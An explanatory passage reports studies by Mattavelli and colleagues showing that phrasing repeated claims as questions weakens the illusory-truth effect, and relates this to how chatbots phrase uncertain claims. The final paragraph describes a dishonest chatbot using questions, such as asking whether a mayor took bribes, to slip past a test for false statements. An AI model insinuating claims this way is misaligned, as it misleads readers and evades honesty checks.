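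A model that has to mention a claim it is unsure about could phrase it as a question. Mattavelli and colleagues tested this with obscure statements such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", half of them true. In an experiment with 325 people, the effect of repetition on belief was d = 1.04 for those who read statements and 0.31 for those who read questions. The reduction was about as large when people who had read the questions later judged the same claims as statements. This matters because a claim that a chatbot poses as a question may turn up elsewhere as a fact.

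The benefit was smaller when people saw a mix of statements and questions, as they would in an ordinary feed. Among 235 people, the effect of repetition was 0.31 for statements and 0.16 for questions. Repetition also made people more certain of their judgments, but less so for questions, perhaps because a question prompts readers to think of other possible answers. The researchers pooled true and false claims, so the results don't show that questions help people tell the two apart.

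A dishonest writer can also use questions to get around an honesty rule. A chatbot that asks whether the mayor took bribes asserts nothing, so a test for false statements would not catch it. The reader would probably still find the accusation slightly more believable the next time they saw it.
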